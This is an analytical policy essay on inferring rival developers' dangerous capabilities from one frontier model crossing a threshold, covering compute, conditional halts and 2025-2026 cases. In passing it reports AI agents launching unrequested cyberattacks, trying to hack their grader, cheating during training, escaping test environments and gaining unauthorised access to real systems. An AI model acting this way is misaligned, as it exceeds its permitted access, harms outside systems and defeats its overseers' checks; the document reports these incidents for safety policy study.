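# Inferring other developers' model capabilities from one frontier model crossing a danger threshold

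## What is being inferred when one developer's model crosses a danger threshold?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, built by a small number of companies that include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies test their models for abilities that could help cause large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A positive result strictly concerns one model, but regulators and rival developers must also decide what to do about models of similar scale elsewhere, most of which nobody has tested for that ability. There is a case for stopping work on those models until someone has tested them if the first result is good evidence about them, but a general stop would mostly delay harmless work if the evidence is weak.

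### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each fragment of text (a "token") from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this one process produces. He proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers.

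A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model and end up with quite different products.

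Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Someone who doesn't know those numbers can instead estimate compute from the hardware and the training time. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

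Regulators like training compute as a measure because they can estimate it before or during a training run, without examining the model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10^26. Training compute doesn't reflect how well the developer used those operations, so effective compute multiplies it by the developer's efficiency at turning compute into capability. A compute factor expresses the efficiency gap between two developers. If one needs three times as much compute to match the other's result, the factor is three.

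### Tests and triggers

Most testing for dangerous capabilities is in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. In biology, developers ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory problems that normally require an experienced virologist. They also run uplift trials, which compare novices who do a task with the model's help to novices who do it without. In cybersecurity, they test the model on practice networks and on software with real flaws, and record how far it gets and how much help it needs. In AI research, they give it engineering and research tasks and compare its results with those of skilled people working under similar limits. This last ability matters because a model that speeds up AI research could make the other dangers arrive sooner. AI helping to build its own successors is usually called recursive self-improvement.

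A trigger is a dangerous-capability threshold whose crossing is meant to set off a halt or other required measures. A crossing is a finding that a model has reached the trigger, which a developer can make by testing or as a precautionary judgement. Developers sometimes rely on precaution because tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. A model that fails basic virology questions, after a serious attempt to elicit good answers, probably poses little biological risk. A model that answers them all may or may not help a novice in a real laboratory, and a trial to find out can take months. A developer may therefore declare a crossing because it cannot rule one out. This matters for inferences about other companies' models because a measured crossing is evidence of what models of that scale can do, whereas a precautionary one may partly reflect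 the limits of the tests.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Testers can give the model tools, allow it many attempts, or train it to stop refusing. A low score after little elicitation could mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't do enough to draw out its abilities.

### Stopping one company or stopping everyone

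A conditional halt is a rule that developers or governments agree on in advance. If a model reaches the trigger, certain work stops until set conditions are met, such as the developer showing that its safeguards are adequate. Whoever drafts the rule has to choose how much work stops.

The narrow version stops only the developer whose model crossed the threshold. It stays within the direct evidence, but it lets every rival continue, including any with an equally dangerous model that it has not tested. It also puts the developer that tested at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for a time in 2026, and its leaders say the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer that expects to be the only one to stop has a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret a borderline result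 as below the threshold.

The broad version stops every run of similar scale. This prevents rivals from gaining from the halt and reduces the danger from models that nobody has examined, but it also stops some runs that would have turned out harmless. In practice, "similar scale" will mean similar training compute, since that is often all an outsider knows about an untested run (one, finished or in progress, whose model nobody has evaluated against the trigger). The broad version also gives the first developer unusual power over its competitors, because its finding about its own model would stop their runs. A provisional halt, which lasts only until the run has been tested, does less harm if the inference proves wrong.

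Some proposals go further and do not wait for a crossing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for a treaty that would postpone AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The case for it rests on the danger of current techniques in general, so, unlike the case for a conditional halt with broad scope, it does not depend on what one company's test implies about another's model.

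### Finished, running and planned

The inference can be about a model that already exists but whose capabilities nobody has yet measured. Testing might settle the question in days or weeks, so the inference is needed only until then. In the meantime, though, employees may be using the model and thieves may copy it. If the developer has already published the parameters, a halt cannot recall them.

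A training run in progress is harder to judge. The developer can test intermediate versions, but a version halfway through pretraining has had little or no post-training, and a poor result does not show how capable the finished model will be. The inference is therefore partly a forecast. Interrupting the run also leaves expensive hardware idle unless the developer can switch it to other work.

If a training run has not begun, there is no model to test. A regulator would have only a plan listing the number of chips, the number of weeks, and perhaps the method. Any inference about the model's capabilities is strictly a forecast about a model that may never exist. It is easier to ask a developer to start later than to interrupt a run, because delay is less disruptive at this stage and there is no model yet to misuse.

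In all of these cases, "has the capability now" is a different claim from "will have it within months". Equal training compute does not establish that a second developer has the capability now. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model reaches the trigger whenever its effective compute exceeds some level T, and that developer A's model crosses with effective compute of 2T. Developer B used the same training compute, but the compute factor between them is three in A's favor, so B's model has effective compute of two thirds of T and falls short. If A's model had reached 4T, B's would have reached four thirds of T and crossed as well. Whether B's model crosses therefore depends on how far A's model exceeded the trigger and how large the efficiency gap is, and an outsider may know neither.

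Suppose B's effective compute grows fourfold a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. In the first case, B would then make up its shortfall in about three and a half months, so it would have a dangerous model within six months even though its current model is not dangerous. The claim that B will have a dangerous model within six months is always at least as probable as the claim that it has one now, provided B keeps working and does not lose ground, but it justifies different measures. Tighter security and an immediate test are warranted if B's model is dangerous now, but a deadline for B to test again may be enough if the danger is some months away.

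The single level T is the weakest part of this account because capability is not one quantity. A model that matches a rival model in cybersecurity may be less capable than it in biology.

### Why the inference might hold, and why it might not

The main reason to generalise from one model to others is that companies build them in much the same way. They train similar kinds of network on largely overlapping public data, several buy chips from the same supplier, and researchers carry ideas from one employer to the next. If Pachocki is right that most of a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, then companies that run that process at similar scale should get broadly similar results. Rival companies' frontier models have tended to reach comparable ability within months of one another.

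Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasons this way about misbehaviour in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested and tried to hack the program grading them. He warns against treating it as one company's failure, notes similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and wants every frontier developer to act as though it had happened to them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives him some support. It lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, along with incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents are weaker evidence of equal capability, because whether a model gets out of a test environment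 depends on how well its developer built the environment as well as on the model's skill, and only disclosed incidents are counted.

The inference is weaker because developers keep their data mixtures, training methods and especially their post-training secret, and much of a model's skill at particular tasks may come from post-training. Pachocki writes that OpenAI thought hard before publishing even basic progress figures, its own loss measurements, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. An outsider who sees only the compute total therefore misses most of what could make two models differ. Also, among companies with similar compute, the first to cross a threshold is likely to be one of the more efficient, or one that put particular effort into that field, so its result probably overstates what the others have.

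A model's danger also depends on more than its capability. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. On that view, two models with identical test scores could pose very different risks, and the one with worse safeguards might belong to a company that has not yet crossed a danger threshold.

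### The proposals of autumn 2026

Several proposals for shared limits appeared between September and November 2026, but none settles what it should mean for other companies when one company's model crosses a danger threshold.

Amodei's September essay came first and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek worldwide coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; he wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and third parties to confirm it. The evaluators would assess training processes as well as finished models, so they could catch a dangerous run early at the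 company where they are embedded. But the three steps, as he lists them, include no capability threshold that triggers a halt, and they don't require a company to act when a rival's model crosses a danger threshold.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, reacted favourably to its proposal to slow the race. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning that race. His worry is stronger for a broad conditional halt, in which a leading company's own test result could stop everyone behind it.

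On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Mascellino's account, the two-page document describes four layers of control: monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board directors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company monitors its own models, including those still in training. The terms Mascellino reports don't require a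 signatory to tell the others when one of its models crosses a danger threshold, or to test its own models when it hears that another company's has.

Two more essays followed on 30 November. In his, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that this period is 60 to 90 days in the proposed law and 14 days in the version Anthropic has adopted for itself. Parekh also reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, the 14 days begin when training ends. They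 restrict what Anthropic does with a finished model and do not stop a run in progress, there or at any other company. The six-week delay holds back only Anthropic's own planned run.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. As Reece points out, Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry mainly about how far ahead of people it should get.

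A limit on level bears more directly on untested runs than a limit on speed, because someone has to establish where each run stands. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, which a developer can compute without testing for dangerous capabilities. In principle, a shared limit could therefore apply to an untested run without anyone having to infer its capabilities from a rival's crossing. But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which a perplexity score alone cannot show. Someone would have to work out which scores correspond to which dangers, presumably from models that developers have tested, and then assume that the same relation holds at companies that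 train their models differently.

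## What happened at other developers after earlier crossings?

If companies that train at similar scale build similarly dangerous models, rivals should declare crossings soon after the first company does. Developers declared enough crossings in biology and cybersecurity between May 2025 and September 2026 to check this roughly. In both fields, a second company declared one within about three months of the first, though the companies were not measuring quite the same thing.

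### Biology in 2025

Anthropic's safety policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 reached the threshold, but it applied the protections as a precaution because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

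OpenAI followed eight weeks later, on 17 July, by rating ChatGPT agent "High" in biology. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the "High" rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The rating was also a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice that much.

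OpenAI had expected to reach this point regardless of what Anthropic found. In February 2025 it warned that its models were close to the threshold. In June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it set out the extra safeguards and testing it was preparing. The two declarations therefore look more like the result of similar progress at both companies than like one company reacting to the other.

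Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August and reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of this kind. Google sets such levels below its danger thresholds to give itself time to respond. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the model's safety results on 20 August. Grok 4 outscored human experts on tests of virology and laboratory protocols. xAI had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, but the company did not declare that the model had crossed a named threshold.

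Four leading developers thus reported serious biological capability within 90 days, the best evidence in the record for generalising from one company to others. But none had shown that its model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all used versions of the same virology test. When several companies' models become too capable for a shared test at about the same time, those companies all lose the ability to rule out danger. Anthropic's announcement may also have made it harder for its rivals to stay silent.

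A declaration also did not guarantee the protection that was supposed to come with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

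### Claude Mythos Preview and the models that matched it

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed a model that it treated as High on its own cybersecurity scale, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic followed on 7 April with the announcement that alarmed governments. It considered Claude Mythos Preview too skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave access only to a small group of large technology companies so that they could strengthen their systems first. Three days later Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI was reportedly preparing a model, known internally as "Spud", that could match Mythos Preview.

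Mythos Preview departed even from Anthropic's own trend. The company tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and until then the scores had risen along a nearly straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's published figures, compares the rate of growth before and after the trend changed. If the change is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is placed at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

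On Anthropic's graph, the score rose from about 153 to about 161 in those two months. The old trend would have added fewer than three points, so Mythos Preview scored roughly five points above the trend, which put it about four months ahead. Taken at face value, the 4.28 figure implies a lead of more than six months. These scores measure general capability rather than cyber capability, and they rest partly on internal tests for which Anthropic may have optimised its models.

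Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, and it returned to the earlier capability trend. Size may explain the difference, since leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier above the Opus models, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that its training took around 10^27 operations. Anthropic credits advances by its human researchers, which it will not describe in public. The cause matters for anyone judging other companies' training runs by their compute. If scale produced the jump, any rival run of 10^27 operations may have produced a similar one, but if unpublished research produced it, a rival could use the same compute and fall well short.

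The clearest match from a rival came on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "competitive with" Mythos on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Sol used about a third as many tokens, though it seemed to trail slightly behind Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic had released earlier that month. OpenAI rated Sol as High, one level below "Critical". In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. So a model roughly equal to the one Anthropic had withheld in April stayed below OpenAI's top threshold, and OpenAI released it to the public in July.

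### The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

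The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets it require an export licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

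The factual grounds for the order are less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

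Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, though, the order responded to a capability that several rival models on the market also had, and the order covered none of those models.

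Within a week, four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this difficulty in a letter to the department dated 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. They asked whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether it had sent, or would send, an equivalent letter to any other developer. A regulator would need answers to the same questions before concluding from one company's crossing that other companies' models had also crossed the threshold.

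In late June two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was how it now handled "models of that caliber". Officials did extend a judgement about one developer's model to another's, but they relied on what OpenAI had shown them of GPT-5.6, in discussions that began before the order against Anthropic, rather than on an estimate of its training compute.

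Both restrictions were short. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the conditions required Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option to reimpose the controls.

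GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after its preview, once the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. A White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had needed permission. Neither restriction required a company to stop training.

### Astra and the pauses of August 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, was at the Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and said it would test the model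 further with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

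The pause had mixed causes, although it looks like a conditional halt working as intended, in which training stops when a model nears a threshold. In July other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the two-week pause followed that incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and in its August post it named both the incident and the early evidence on Astra. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how a company would act on a capability result alone.

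OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working through that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI, which was well resourced and had full access to the model, took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding.

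Anthropic, by contrast, publicly held that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 14 August risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that staff were using Model 2 heavily and that the company was not slowing development broadly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts that Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones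 continued.

The contrast was smaller than it appeared. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it too had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some cyber evaluations, after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company told Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it had wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its test environments. From 18 to 31 August, outsiders therefore knew of a training pause at only one of the two leading companies, although both had paused some training.

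Neither company seems to have known much about the other's unreleased models. OpenAI could compare its work with Mythos 5, which partners already had, but Anthropic did not describe Model 2 publicly until a week after the first Astra announcement. OpenAI's August posts mention no rival's model. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, so its assessment of Model 2 did not cover Astra. After 7 August, Anthropic could read that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, but the announcement contained no scores. Anthropic also admitted it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

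Neither company's published account indicates that it retested its own models because of what the other had found about capability, and there is no sign that the Astra finding led Anthropic to do so. Anthropic did check its own models within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the escape. It writes that the disclosure prompted this July investigation, which found three incidents of unauthorised access.

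Model 2 would have been the most obvious target of a broad halt on 7 August, but it is hard to say whether stopping work on it would have been justified. Sol had trailed slightly behind Mythos 5 in June. Model 2 was somewhat better than Mythos 5 and Astra was much better than Sol, which doesn't establish whether Model 2 or Astra, both unreleased, was stronger. *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 4 September OpenAI was saying Astra had overtaken Anthropic. If that was also true of cyber skills, Model 2 may have been below the Critical level throughout.

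### How much the lags can show

The table gives the nearest counterpart at another company for each declaration, using the date on which the company made it public.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Tested or precautionary | Time until the next comparable declaration elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology | Precautionary | 8 weeks (OpenAI) |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology | Precautionary | 2 weeks (Google DeepMind, early warning only) |
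| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology | Tested, early warning only | 3 weeks (xAI, test results without a declared crossing) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, first model treated as High | Cyber | Precautionary | About 2 months (Anthropic) |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Tested | 11 weeks (OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 7 August 2026, confirmed 1 September | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber | Precautionary, then tested | No clear counterpart |

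Lags of two to eleven weeks support the claim that a leading rival will have a comparable model within six months more than the claim that it already has one. The rows are not independent, since the three biology declarations belong to one episode and the first two cyber rows arguably belong to another. That leaves two episodes. A rival followed within three months in both, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time even if rivals followed that quickly in only half of all episodes.

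The cyber lags also depend on which models one treats as equivalent. Anthropic is two months behind if Mythos Preview is matched with OpenAI's February model, but eleven weeks ahead if it is matched with GPT-5.6 Sol and seventeen weeks ahead if it is matched with Astra. OpenAI has a written definition of its Critical level, whereas Anthropic's April announcement was a decision to restrict one model's release, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. The biology comparison is a little easier because Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both concern help to people with limited training, but Google's early warning sits below its actual threshold and xAI named no threshold.

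The date a developer declares a crossing is also a poor guide to when its model gained the capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made their 2025 biology declarations on the day they launched the model, so those lags partly reflect the time between product launches. Mythos Preview was already in reinforcement learning in February, when Anthropic undid three days of its training after noticing signs of cheating, so the model existed at least five weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government before 12 June, at least two weeks before the preview. The true gap between the two companies could therefore be shorter or longer than eleven weeks. Astra is the only case in which a developer announced a possible crossing well before release.

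The table also leaves out every developer that declared nothing, whether it never assessed its comparable model for dangerous capabilities or did so and didn't publish the result. The lags therefore describe a few rich companies that publish safety results, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. A halt on all runs of similar compute would also reach developers outside that group. How quickly know-how spreads matters more for those developers, and the record so far contains almost nothing about them.

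## How much do developers differ in what they get from the same training compute?

For models released up to early 2025, developers commonly differed threefold or more in how much they got from the same training compute. The gaps were often much larger among small models. At the frontier, where a halt would apply, the public figures are too uncertain to show whether the leading companies are nearly equal or differ several-fold.

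*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure these gaps. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard for openly published models. The researchers gathered training token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers, and calculated compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

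### From test scores to compute factors

A test score cannot rise above 100%, so extra compute adds fewer and fewer points as a model nears the top. Mertens and colleagues therefore correct each score for lucky guesses and convert it into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 69% has log-odds of about 0.79. On this scale, scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fit this equation:

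log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect is the progress the whole field shared, across three periods of nine to twelve months each. Each of ten major developers has its own developer effect, which is how much better its models do, on average, than small developers' models with the same compute and date. The model effect is whatever remains.

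Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent compute factor. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.69, so matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. All of that gain had occurred by the middle period.

The developers' factors range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia, with Microsoft just below at 60.5. The table applies the formula to Mertens and colleagues' published coefficients. Its third column shows how far one standard error would move each factor, ignoring the uncertainty in the 0.79. The last column uses the larger half of the major developers' models, where tenfold compute adds only 0.47, and sets the lowest developer, Meta, to 1.

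| Developer | Factor relative to small developers, all models | One standard error multiplies or divides it by | Factor relative to Meta, larger models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 1.2 | no estimate |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 01-AI | 23 | 1.6 | 4 |
| xAI | 13 | 9 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Google | 6 | 1.8 | 8 |
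| Meta | 5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7 |

The ranking depends heavily on which models one counts. Microsoft drops to the middle among larger models; its best-known models in these years were the small Phi series, which were trained largely on synthetic text. Of the companies in the table, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the ones where a model crossing a danger threshold would matter most. Across all models, the most efficient of these four is only about twice as efficient as the least. Among larger models, xAI is 6.6 times as efficient as Google, while OpenAI and Anthropic differ by less than a factor of two.

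Those four estimates rest on few models, and one standard error multiplies or divides OpenAI's factor by seven. The errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are probably correlated, because their models are all among the largest and a wrong slope would shift all three factors together. The gaps between the three may therefore be more certain than the factors themselves, but we cannot tell from these data which of the three developers was the most efficient.

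A developer effect is also only an average, and models from the same company vary widely around it. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. If a typical model with that compute scored 50%, the more efficient model would score about 65% and the less efficient one about 35%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio is 186. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Estimates of a dangerous skill from compute could be unreliable for the same reason, because such skills are also narrower than general knowledge and developers can put more or less effort into them.

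Two flagship runs at leading companies would probably differ in efficiency by less than 41-fold, because the sample includes models tuned for special purposes and any error in a model's estimated compute shows up as a difference in efficiency. Still, even setting aside differences between companies, a company's own record is a weaker guide to its next model than one might expect.

### Why compute can explain the frontier and still not predict a rival's model

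Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the researchers' own group, describes this performance as "explained by scale alone". The 80% to 90% figure does not show that two frontier runs with equal compute will perform almost alike, or that when one company's model crosses a danger threshold, other models trained at the same scale have crossed it too.

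The figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods. These were Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, or 3.7 powers of ten. Each power of ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, so compute added 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3 because, relative to other models from the same developer, GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than Llama 2 70B did.

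A 5,000-fold increase in compute outweighs almost any difference in skill between developers. But the runs covered by a halt on similar compute vary much less in compute. If "similar" means within a factor of three, differences in compute can account for at most 0.38 of log-odds, whereas the 41-fold scatter is worth about 1.27. Compute is therefore little help in judging which of two such runs will produce the more capable model.

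The paper also estimates how much of the variation in scores compute explains, which is closer to what a regulator needs. The share is 32% across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Among the larger half of those 122, about 39% of the variation remains unexplained after accounting for compute, period and developer. These samples still span a wide range of compute, so compute would explain less of the variation within a narrow band.

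The growth result supports a halt in one respect. A run with a hundredth of the crossing model's compute is unlikely to match that model, because few developers could make up a hundredfold deficit through skill at the same date. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to exclude runs that are much too small, but a much worse way to rank the runs that remain.

### What the study leaves uncertain at the frontier

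The compute figures for large proprietary models are mostly outside estimates. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues took them from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They list GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, about 40 times California's threshold. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would contribute 0.79 less to GPT-4.5's gain and the model effect would improve by the same amount, removing more than half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency. When the researchers repeated their analysis without those 16 models, compute remained the largest source of progress at the frontier, but leaving models out doesn't correct the efficiency estimates for the closed companies that were removed.

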